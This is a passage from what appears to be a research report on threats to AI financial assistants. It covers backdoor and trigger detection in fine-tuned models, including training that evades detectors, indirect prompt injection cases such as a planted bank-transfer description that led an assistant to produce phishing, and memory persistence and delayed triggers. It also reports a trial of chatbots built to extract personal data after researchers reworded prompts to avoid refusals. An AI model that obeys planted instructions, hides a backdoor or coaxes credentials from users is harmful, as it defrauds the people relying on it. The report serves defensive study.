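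The scanner then looks for recurring strings and tries pieces of them as triggers. It favours strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, that change its usual output, and that make the output more predictable. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour. A candidate doesn't have to be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to start the routine.

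The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, which would mean flagging many clean models in a large library.

Credential theft would probably be harder to find, because the scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the output is always the same. A thief might use a topic as the trigger and send different details for each user. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that depend on context. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memorisation approach on one of their own backdoors, whose trigger resembled a topic, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

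Their own method may suit topics better. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the calculations differ most.

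Prompts close to the trigger also stand out, which gives an auditor a clue to its subject. In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by suspicion and scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.18. The method scored only 0.40 on a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they assumed any large collection would contain them. An auditor who leaves out questions about missing payments might not get the clue.

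Even knowing the malicious action may not be enough to find the condition that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a meaning-based trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its base

Other methods look for the backdoor in the difference between a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract one set of weights from the other:

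ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

They then use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most. While the model runs, a monitor checks how closely its internal calculations line up with these directions and flags unusual values. Across nine backdoor set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. These backdoors switched off the model's refusals and did not steal data. Without the base model, detection ranged from perfect to near chance.

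Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a wider range for the same method, 56% to 100%. Khilar's own method works without running the suspect model. It calculates how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with those from a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The token that stands out most is the likely trigger, and it was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

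An attacker who knows about the test can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty for showing up in this measurement, the test found none of them, and they worked as well as before. Finding the trace also isn't enough to remove the backdoor. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

Model size is another problem, since Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar also cites research on poisoned adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. In that research, the detection score fell from perfect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance.

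This agrees with the findings of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concluded that weight analysis is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger arguably worked best, but took much more computing. The report describes completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem, so an operator that finds one would do better to replace the model than to repair it.

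### Checking where a model came from

Comparing a model with its base is useful only if the operator knows which base it came from. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, lets publishers name the base model. According to *modelDNA* (2026), this is optional, nobody verifies what publishers enter, and more than 60% of the models on the site don't document any parent. Models can also inherit vulnerabilities from their parents (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026), so an operator may also need to know about earlier generations.

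Researchers have developed several ways to check a model's ancestry. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses only the weights. On the test models, it perfectly separated true descendants, including compressed ones, from models trained independently and from models trained to imitate another model's output. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA-2. The modelDNA tool compares a sample of a model's weights with a database of known base models and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. The sample is at most a few hundred megabytes, while a full 7-billion-parameter model is about 15 gigabytes.

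An operator that can't see a model's weights can instead compare its outputs with another model's to test whether one was derived from the other. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived were correctly identified.

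These checks can expose a false claim about a model's origin and show an auditor which base model to compare it with, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor. SilentCall's poisoned agents, for example, are derived from Qwen3, so they should pass an accurate ancestry test.

A model can contain a backdoor even if its original publisher is honest. Volunteers and firms often release compressed versions of popular models that run on cheaper hardware, and many people download these instead of the originals. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever repackages a model this way can also add a backdoor. An operator can avoid this particular risk by getting the weights from the original publisher and compressing them itself.

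## Malicious instructions that arrive in outside data

An assistant can harm its users even if its builder is honest and its model is clean. Assistants read web pages, emails, documents and bank records, and other people write much of that text. Planting instructions in such text is called indirect prompt injection, and security researchers have used it against real banks' assistants.

### The first demonstrations

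*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Its targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in hidden comments on their own local pages to avoid exposing the public to the attack.

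In one test, with researchers playing the victim, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. The planted text contained this goal but no instructions on how to persuade the user, and the model added on its own that the offer would soon expire. An attacker could then collect the login in the chat or through a link to a fake sign-in page.

In another test, the assistant tried to learn the user's real name. If the user did not give it at first, the assistant could ask again later, so reading one page affected the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat's filter ended the chat when a user typed a prohibited prompt, but let similar text through when it came from a web page.

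### The bunq case

Three years later, the same kind of attack worked inside a bank's own app. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by Blue41, a security company. Its client, bunq, is an online bank with more than 20 million customers, and bunq's assistant answers questions about their accounts.

The attacker's only step was to send the customer €0.02 with an instruction in the transfer's description field. The instruction took effect only when the customer asked the app an ordinary question, such as what their recent transactions were. The app then fetched the records, including the attacker's transfer, and passed them to the model. The model followed the instruction and produced a phishing message disguised as a genuine request from the bank to log in again.

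Such a message can be very convincing. It appears in the bank's app, in reply to a question the customer has just asked, and it can mention the customer's real transactions because the assistant has access to them. An ordinary phishing email has none of these advantages. The attacker also needs no access to the customer's phone and does not have to persuade the customer to open anything.

bunq already had filters against prompt injection. In Blue41's tests, a crude injection set off a filter with high confidence, but a carefully worded one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data. The text became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account details.

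Blue41 and bunq discussed several remedies: giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies and monitoring the assistant for unusual output. They then tested bunq's fixes and found that these resolved the vulnerability.

This was a controlled demonstration rather than a theft, so it shows that the attack could work on bunq's assistant but not how often it would have succeeded. Blue41 has a commercial interest in its conclusion that filters alone are not enough, but researchers with no stake in the case have reached it too.

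### Taking over a banking session

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack that would not require the customer to reveal anything. The security firm tested the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The bank's website treated some of the text in the assistant's replies as web page code, so planted text that reached a reply could run a program in the customer's browser while they were logged in. This long-known kind of flaw is called cross-site scripting.

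The testers demonstrated the attack with a PDF that contained invisible text. The program ran when a customer uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee named in it. The testers also tried payment references, but they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own message, so this demonstration is weaker evidence than the bunq case that a transfer alone would have been enough.

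The test program only retrieved the account's email address and sent it to an outside server. Positive Security judged that only multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code) could have stopped a malicious program from emptying the account.

The firm reported the flaw on July 13, 2026, and the bank fixed it within two days by displaying the assistant's replies as plain text. The fix blocked this route but did not make the model better at ignoring planted instructions. Operators can therefore use ordinary web security to prevent some of the worst outcomes even when the model fails.

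### Phishing emails aimed at assistants

Criminals have begun to try injection too. On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda described real phishing emails that contained one message for the recipient and another for their AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the visible message offered a password-protected attachment, which is difficult for security software to scan. Opening it would lead to malware or stolen credentials. The hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, giving the attacker a second chance with a recipient who had ignored the email.

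In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to falsely list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who made the change could send the company's money to the attacker.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no confirmed victims, so the emails are evidence only of attempts. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text may not reach the model, depending on how each tool extracts an email's contents. Barracuda recommends that operators remove invisible text before passing an email to the model, but this would not stop a visible instruction, such as one in a payment description.

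### Why models confuse data with instructions

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, set the problem out formally. An app joins an instruction s and some data x into one prompt, and the model f should return the right answer y:

f(s ‖ x) = y

The symbol ‖ means that one text follows the other. An attacker who can edit the data replaces x with x′, which includes an instruction of their own. The attack succeeds if the model returns the attacker's answer:

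f(s ‖ x′) = y_attack

The model has to work out from the meaning and context of each passage whether to follow it or just use it as information.

Developers use special markers to show the model which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train it to give each source a different level of authority. The model should use text from a tool to inform its answer but never follow instructions in it.

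In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label to identify its source. They built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal calculations to estimate which source the model has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text under different labels so that the probes would learn only the effect of the labels.

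They then took text written in the style of a user's message and labelled it as tool output. If labels governed the model's calculations, the probes should have identified the text as tool output. In one model, the probes instead assigned an average probability of 88% to the text being the user's and 9% to it coming from a tool.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but a further experiment supports confusion as the explanation. When the researchers reworded planted text to remove the style it imitated but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

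A model can also resist an injection because the injection resembles attacks it saw in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences depend mostly on memorising such attacks. That would explain why models do well on published tests but fail against attacks with new wording.

### Attacks that persist and spread

The early attacks on Bing Chat ended with the conversation. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that injection has since come to resemble malware, which enters a system and then works through several steps. They divide an attack into seven stages:

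| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's prompt |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training or rules against the action |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for useful data and tools on the attacker's behalf |
| Persistence | The instruction survives for later use |
| Command and control | The assistant fetches new instructions from the attacker |
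| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, devices or users |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or a payment |

Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 covered four or more stages of an attack, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. None of the 36 covered more than five. These counts show what has become possible but don't measure how common such attacks are, because many of the cases were researchers' demonstrations and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent ones. One demonstration from August 2024 used a malicious email to extract multi-factor authentication codes through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant.

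Persistence matters most for a hidden routine, and it takes two main forms. In the first, planted text can remain in an email, calendar entry or document until a question causes the assistant to retrieve it. The bunq transfer, for example, stayed in the customer's records until they asked about their transactions. In the second, stronger form, the attacker gets the assistant to save the instruction in its long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. The platform may then add it to every later conversation, whatever the subject.

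Greshake and colleagues showed a simple version of this in 2023 with a test app that could save notes. After a reset, the app behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, which contained the planted instruction. In September 2024, another researcher demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. A web page ChatGPT visited planted an instruction in its memory that made it keep sending out data in later sessions.

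Injected instructions can also have a trigger. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks in which the planted text tells the assistant to act only after the user's next ordinary message. The delay gets around designs that restrict an assistant's actions while it is reading outside data. If the injected instructions have a trigger and are saved in the assistant's memory, an outsider can create something close to an instruction backdoor.

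To limit persistence, Brodt and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything before the assistant saves it to long-term memory. However, the user may miss a suspicious entry. Regularly resetting the memory would remove the malicious instruction, but also the useful facts the user turned memory on to keep.

### Less control than a malicious builder

An outsider has much less control than a malicious builder. The builder of the budgeting app chose its instructions and ran the server that received the stolen details. The person who sent €0.02 to a bunq customer could write only in one short field, and the attack depended on the customer asking the right question and the model following the planted text. That text also had less authority than the bank's instructions.

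The outsider gains the victim's trust in return. Someone might hesitate to give a password to an unfamiliar budgeting app, but they have little reason to doubt a request that appears in their own bank's app and includes correct details of last week's purchases. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, says people have learned to distrust email but not yet their assistant.

Reviewing the app before publication won't find the attack, because the app contains nothing malicious at that point. The harmful text arrives later and can differ for each victim. But the operator of a legitimate app knows which text came from outside, so it can label that text, restrict what the model does after reading it, or withhold it from the model.

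### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defences add something to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to show which text to trust. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model returns to the original task. Neither requires retraining, and an operator can add both in an afternoon.

These two defences work well against known attacks but badly against an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking-style tasks for assistants. The success rate of fixed attacks was as low as 1%, but it rose above 95% for both defences when an automated search revised the attacks in response to the results. Contestants in a red-teaming competition, where people try to break a system so that its makers can improve it, also found hundreds of successful attacks.

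More recent tests had similar results. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences with questions about documents that contained planted text, designed to resemble the document's subject. Two defences that rely on reminders or instructions let through 61% and 80% of attacks, and more than 97% when the documents were longer. Two others stopped most attacks only by ignoring the document, so they answered fewer than 10% of the questions about the shorter documents correctly. A bank assistant that ignored transaction records would also resist attacks planted in them, but it couldn't answer customers' questions about their transactions.

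The paper's own method, which filters out passages that seem irrelevant to the question, did better. On the shorter documents, 4.8% of attacks succeeded and accuracy in answering questions was 85%. On longer documents, 23% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 65%. A relevance filter could also miss the bunq attack, because a transfer description is relevant when a customer asks about recent transfers.

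### Detecting an injection with a second model

An app can also have a separate model inspect outside text first. In known-answer detection, the defender tells this model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the app rejects the text.

This defence had nearly perfect results until Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack for it. Their planted text took effect only during the real task, not during the check. Detection fell to as low as 1.5%, while the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time. The defence failed for the same reason that testing an app without its trigger fails, because the test produces only normal behaviour.

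Ordinary classifiers did little better in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three commercial or open detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine business notes, so a stricter detector would also have blocked legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which matches Blue41's experience at bunq.

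### Building the separation into the model

Developers can also train a model to respect the boundary. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a method that reserves certain markers for the app's designer and trains the model to follow only the instructions between them. Training on a fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, allowed 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but 96% of the adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

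Newer training methods use more varied attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Asokan, 2026) presents a method that teaches the model to check its decisions against the user's task. A simulated attacker generates the training examples and is rewarded for variety. In tests on two models, six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. The models remained mostly as useful as before. This is a large improvement on earlier training methods, though a different attacker might still succeed more often.

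A more fundamental change is to build the origin of each piece of text into the model's internal calculations, where an outsider's writing style should have less influence. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tested this on a model with 8 billion parameters. No attack succeeded on three sets of test data that differed from its training data. The best prompt-based defence allowed 12% of attacks on one of these sets and 27% on another. The undefended model allowed only 17% on the latter, so marking the text had let more attacks through.

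A score of zero on test data is not a guarantee, as the earlier defences showed. The method also requires changes to the model, so a builder who rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't add it. But unlike reminders in the prompt, it addresses the cause that Ye and colleagues identified.

### Restricting what outside text can affect

An operator can also design the app on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. In a plan-then-execute design, the assistant decides which tools to use from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. A planted instruction then can't add an action, such as a payment, to the plan, but Brodt and colleagues point out that it can still change the details of a planned action.

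This design would probably not have stopped the bunq attack. The customer asked for a summary of transactions, and the phishing message arrived in that summary without any extra action. Removing the description field from the model's input would have stopped it, but the model could then no longer answer questions that depend on descriptions. The app could also show the transaction list directly from the bank's records, without using the model. Limits on links and outgoing data would reduce the damage from any attacks that still succeed.

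A stricter form of separation uses one model for the user's request and another for untrusted text. Brodt and colleagues rate this as one of the few defences that can prevent injection from reaching the main model, but they also consider it difficult to build and restrictive for users. An assistant is less useful if it cannot freely combine a question with a document.

### How well current models resist

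Models differ greatly in how well they resist malicious instructions in outside data. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks using text planted in technical documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 56% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. A builder who chooses a small model to save money may therefore get one that is much easier to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate matters when attempts are cheap. If an attacker targeted a bank's assistant through two-cent transfers and 0.5% of them worked, 10,000 transfers would cost €200 and produce about 50 phishing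 messages. Contest rates don't carry over directly to a particular app, though, and the bank might notice the pattern before all the transfers were sent.

Models have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026, attacks people had written for such a contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then used cooperating AI agents to search for new attacks in 100 simulated tasks. These agents could reliably get even models that had seemed robust to follow planted instructions, and every model tested was less resistant to more capable attackers.

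The test was harsher than normal use in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products, and the planted instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request for a bank password. They chose harmless actions to measure whether a model considers where an instruction comes from, rather than whether it recognises a crime. A phishing message can also be hard to recognise as a crime, because banks do sometimes ask customers to log in again.

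## How a chatbot gets users to reveal financial details

An app with a hidden routine can ask users for their financial details, as the budgeting app did when it offered to look into a missing payment, or it can take details they have already typed, uploaded or stored.

### Taking what is already there

When an app takes existing data, the user never sees a suspicious question. Back-Reveal, the weight backdoor described earlier, did this by looking up stored profile details. Tao and colleagues described a hypothetical custom GPT that checks tax forms and secretly forwards the user's Social Security number. The user has no reason to withhold the number because it belongs on the form.

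In *GPT IN SHEEP'S CLOTHING*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) built a working custom GPT that offered psychological support and forwarded users' messages to an outside server. When a user asked for a private conversation, the GPT seemed to agree but sent that message to the server too. Antebi and colleagues point out that the same attack would work in other fields where people look for help, including finance.

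People share a lot of sensitive information with chatbots. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of real ChatGPT conversations in which users revealed medical records and payslips. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports a study of ten people. Eight showed no sign of considering whether to protect the sensitive information in their task material, and they shared most of it with the chatbot.

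The two methods suit different credentials. Someone who uploads a bank statement or an invoice may reveal account or card details without thinking about it. A password is less likely to appear in a conversation about budgeting, and a one-time code soon expires, so a thief will usually have to ask for either.

### A trial with 502 people

Zhan and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test how well a chatbot can extract personal information by asking for it. They recruited people with chatbot experience through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and paid them $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers removed those who failed attention checks, hardly chatted or gave the same survey answer throughout, which left 502 participants. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and learned its real purpose at the end.

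Each participant talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four kinds of system prompt with three open models: the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The benign chatbots only held a conversation. The direct ones openly asked for personal details throughout. The user-benefit ones were supposed to answer the user's question first and then ask for something in return. The reciprocal ones also sympathised with the user, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

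All three models refused when the researchers directly told them to collect personal information. The researchers got around these refusals by describing the task differently in the system prompt. Refusals are therefore weak protection, at least for ordinary personal details and for models of that generation.

A program then searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, from names and ages to credit card numbers and SWIFT codes, which identify banks in international transfers. To check the program's results, one researcher coded 60 conversations by hand. The two agreed well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

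Participants revealed significantly more to all three kinds of malicious chatbot than to the benign ones, most of which collected almost no information. The largest model collected more than the two smaller ones, but participants did not find it more intrusive.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with an ordinary web form. They invited another 50 people to enter personal details in the form for a more personalised chat, and only 12 (24%) entered anything. In contrast, more than 90% of participants disclosed personal information to each of the two most successful of the nine malicious chatbots (39 of 40 and 40 of 43). Both ran on the largest model.

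Participants answered 84% and 88% of the two chatbots' explicit questions, while only three people completed the whole form, all with false information. The form was also easier to decline, because it had a button for continuing without giving any data and requested data only once, while a chatbot could keep asking. Part of the gap may therefore come from persistence rather than from conversation itself. This makes little difference to a thief, who can always make a chatbot persistent.

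### Sympathy drew less data but fewer lies

In the trial, the direct and user-benefit chatbots both extracted significantly more data than the reciprocal chatbot, which used sympathy. The paper and King's College London's announcement of the results, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), both describe the reciprocal strategy as the most effective, but this does not mean it extracted the most data.

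| Kind of chatbot | Personal data disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most, about level with user-benefit | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, about level with direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than benign | Lowest of the malicious kinds | 4 |

For the last column, Zhan and colleagues took a sample of participants who admitted giving the chatbot false data and compared what they had typed with their Prolific records. They confirmed false data in 40 cases, 33 of which involved a direct or user-benefit chatbot.

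The reciprocal chatbots were "most effective" in that they collected a fair amount of data without making people wary. Participants trusted them about as much as the benign chatbots and found their questions about as relevant and justified. One participant said the conversation made them feel "comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns". A minority found the stories about other people artificial, but nobody complained about the supportive tone.

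The direct and user-benefit chatbots may have had similar results because they behaved alike. In 54% of conversations, the direct chatbots answered the user's request before asking for data, although they weren't instructed to.

Accuracy matters more to a thief than to a marketing firm, because a made-up card number is worthless. But the trial does not show which strategy would produce the largest number of accurate details, because the researchers could check only facts that Prolific already held, such as age and country, and only for some participants.

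The university's announcement also states that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. This multiple is large partly because the benign chatbots collected so little, so the total amount revealed could still be small.

Many people who talked to the direct chatbots thought the chatbots asked for too much, but still gave them information. Surveys alone would suggest that people are more guarded. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people considering hypothetical scenarios were unwilling to let a chatbot see their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The difference may be partly because the survey asked about handing over everything at once, while a chatbot asks for one small thing at a time.

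### From hobbies to bank details

Participants in the trial most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Income was among the 30 most common categories, but participants gave such sensitive details less often. Zhan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more careful with these details, or that the chatbots may have asked for them less.

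The program looked for card numbers, but the paper gives no count of them or of passwords. Other researchers can't count them either, because Zhan and colleagues published their code and questionnaires but withheld the conversations. They could not reliably remove every identifying detail. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can get people to talk about themselves, but very little evidence about whether it can get them to reveal bank credentials.

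The trial's results are also hard to apply to banking for other reasons. The participants were experienced survey-takers who were used to giving researchers their age and occupation, and they may have trusted a chatbot that came with a university study. Each had only one session, whereas the budgeting app's user had months to come to trust it. The trial also used models from 2024 or earlier.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, ran a smaller experiment in which chatbots did seek particular kinds of information. They recruited 84 people in China, mostly university students, who each held nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. The chatbots' persuasive strategies ranged from gradually steering the conversation towards a sensitive subject to outright deception. One version chose its strategy based on the user's responses and obtained the type of information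 it sought in 73% of conversations.

When the chatbots targeted financial information, they obtained some in 60% of conversations. For "authenticating" information, the category closest to passwords, the rate was 44%. Chatbots that sought personal information of any kind got financial details about 18% of the time and never got authenticating details. An attacker who wants credentials apparently has to target them deliberately, which helps reviewers because a deliberate request leaves evidence in the conversation.

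These percentages overstate the danger to bank accounts. They cover broad categories, so a remark about a tight budget and a card number could both count as financial information. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, although participants said afterwards that they had used real information. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The success rate without any persuasive strategy is given as 20.2% in one place and 32.7% in another, with no explanation.

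The paper describes one attempt to get a password, in which the chatbot asked for a participant's login to a work system on the pretext of connecting to it. The participant refused because company policy forbade sharing it, and the chatbot dropped the subject and went back to being helpful. Banks have long told customers to decide in advance never to share a password for any reason, and this refusal fits that advice, though one case proves little.

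The chatbots also obtained more of the target information in conversations about study or work than in those about everyday life. Zhang, Bai and colleagues attribute this to how naturally the question fitted into the conversation. Users of a money app already expect questions about accounts and payments, so the app needs less lead-up before asking for the financial details it is designed to collect.

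Zhang, Bai and colleagues varied the model that chose the strategy, but GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw. Their experiment therefore does not quite support their additional conclusion that the attack works with small, cheap models.

Newer models will still pursue a hidden aim when a system prompt tells them to. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to steer people towards harmful choices without admitting it. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked for help managing their money towards high-risk decisions. The experiment measured changes in people's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the model would ask for a password.

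### What the platform's name adds

A stranger's budgeting app can seem more trustworthy in ChatGPT than on an unknown website, because people already know and use ChatGPT. Antebi and colleagues warned in January 2024 that users would extend their trust in OpenAI to apps that OpenAI had not made.

The platform's design made this mistake easy. Builders who wanted to stay anonymous could not publish in the GPT Store, but they could share a GPT by link. A GPT opened this way looked much like one from the store, so a user could reasonably assume that OpenAI had accepted it. ChatGPT asked for permission before the psychology GPT contacted the outside server, but Antebi and colleagues expected few users to open the request and check what it would send, because users trusted the platform. Another of their GPTs offered computer help and gave users a link to a fake login page. The researchers expected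 users to trust this link too, because ChatGPT often supplies links to further information.

All of this is plausible, but Antebi and colleagues did not test it on users. A proper test would show people the same app with and without OpenAI's name and compare what they typed. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, participants reported being about as willing to give the same information to a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT as to the one in the study. This is only a hint that a famous name may not be necessary to get ordinary personal details, and passwords could well be different.

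Antebi and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could detect their seven malicious GPTs. When they gave it transcripts of the conversations, it recognised the attacks that gave users dangerous code but missed the ones that stole information. When they gave it the builders' instructions, files and connections instead, it detected every attack. One likely reason is that the theft of a message doesn't appear in the conversation, while the instruction to send it is visible in the app's set-up. They tested only their own malicious apps, so they didn't measure how often ChatGPT would wrongly flag honest ones.

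### Do warnings help?

No published trial appears to have tested whether warnings stop people from giving information to a chatbot that is trying to collect it. Researchers have tested whether warnings help people resist a chatbot's influence, but their results differ widely.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no warning, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout, stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement could also harm their relationships and well-being.

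The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but people remained about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The differences on these last two measures were all less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though the margins of error allow for a real effect of up to about a fifth, which would still be small.

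Smith and colleagues had much better results with more specific warnings. They randomly assigned 488 people to talk to their manipulative chatbot with or without an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative words, the tactic and the aim it might serve. People with DISARM shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim than people without it.

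The two experiments differed in the chatbot, the subject and the outcome as well as in how specific the warnings were, so they can't show that specific warnings work and general ones don't. DISARM also had a large advantage because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and DISARM could read the plan instead of working out the tactic from the reply. A real thief's app would not provide that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs.

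Platform operators can detect requests for credentials more easily than they can detect manipulation. Deciding whether a sympathetic remark is manipulative takes judgement, but the list of credentials that OpenAI's plugin guidelines forbid is short. An operator could therefore show a warning whenever an app asks for anything on the list, and tell the user that no app on the platform is allowed to ask for it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues recommend timely alerts like this over fixed banners, which people soon ignore. They suggest triggering the alerts when an app repeatedly asks questions unrelated to the task. This would work poorly for a budgeting app, where questions about money are always relevant, so a fixed list of forbidden items seems safer. The operator would still have to recognise indirect requests, and nobody has measured how many users would heed the alert.

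A thief may have the data as soon as the user presses send, so the timing of any protection matters. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* tested a panel that flagged sensitive information before users sent it. Of the nine people who tried to send such information, three disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged. They made little effort to protect details the panel had missed, so a tool that misses an account number may leave the user no safer. *Disclose with Care* (2026) studied 188 people, some of whom could edit the transcript after an interview with a chatbot. Editing with help from AI reduced the personal data they disclosed. Such editing is useful when an honest researcher is waiting for the final transcript, but it is too late if the app has already sent each message to a server.

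Even a well-timed warning works only if the user has a reason to stop. Someone who uploads a tax form wants the app to read it, and will probably dismiss an alert that the form contains personal data. In such cases the operator has to let the app use the information but limit where it can be sent.

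## How captured data leaves the platform and how operators can stop it

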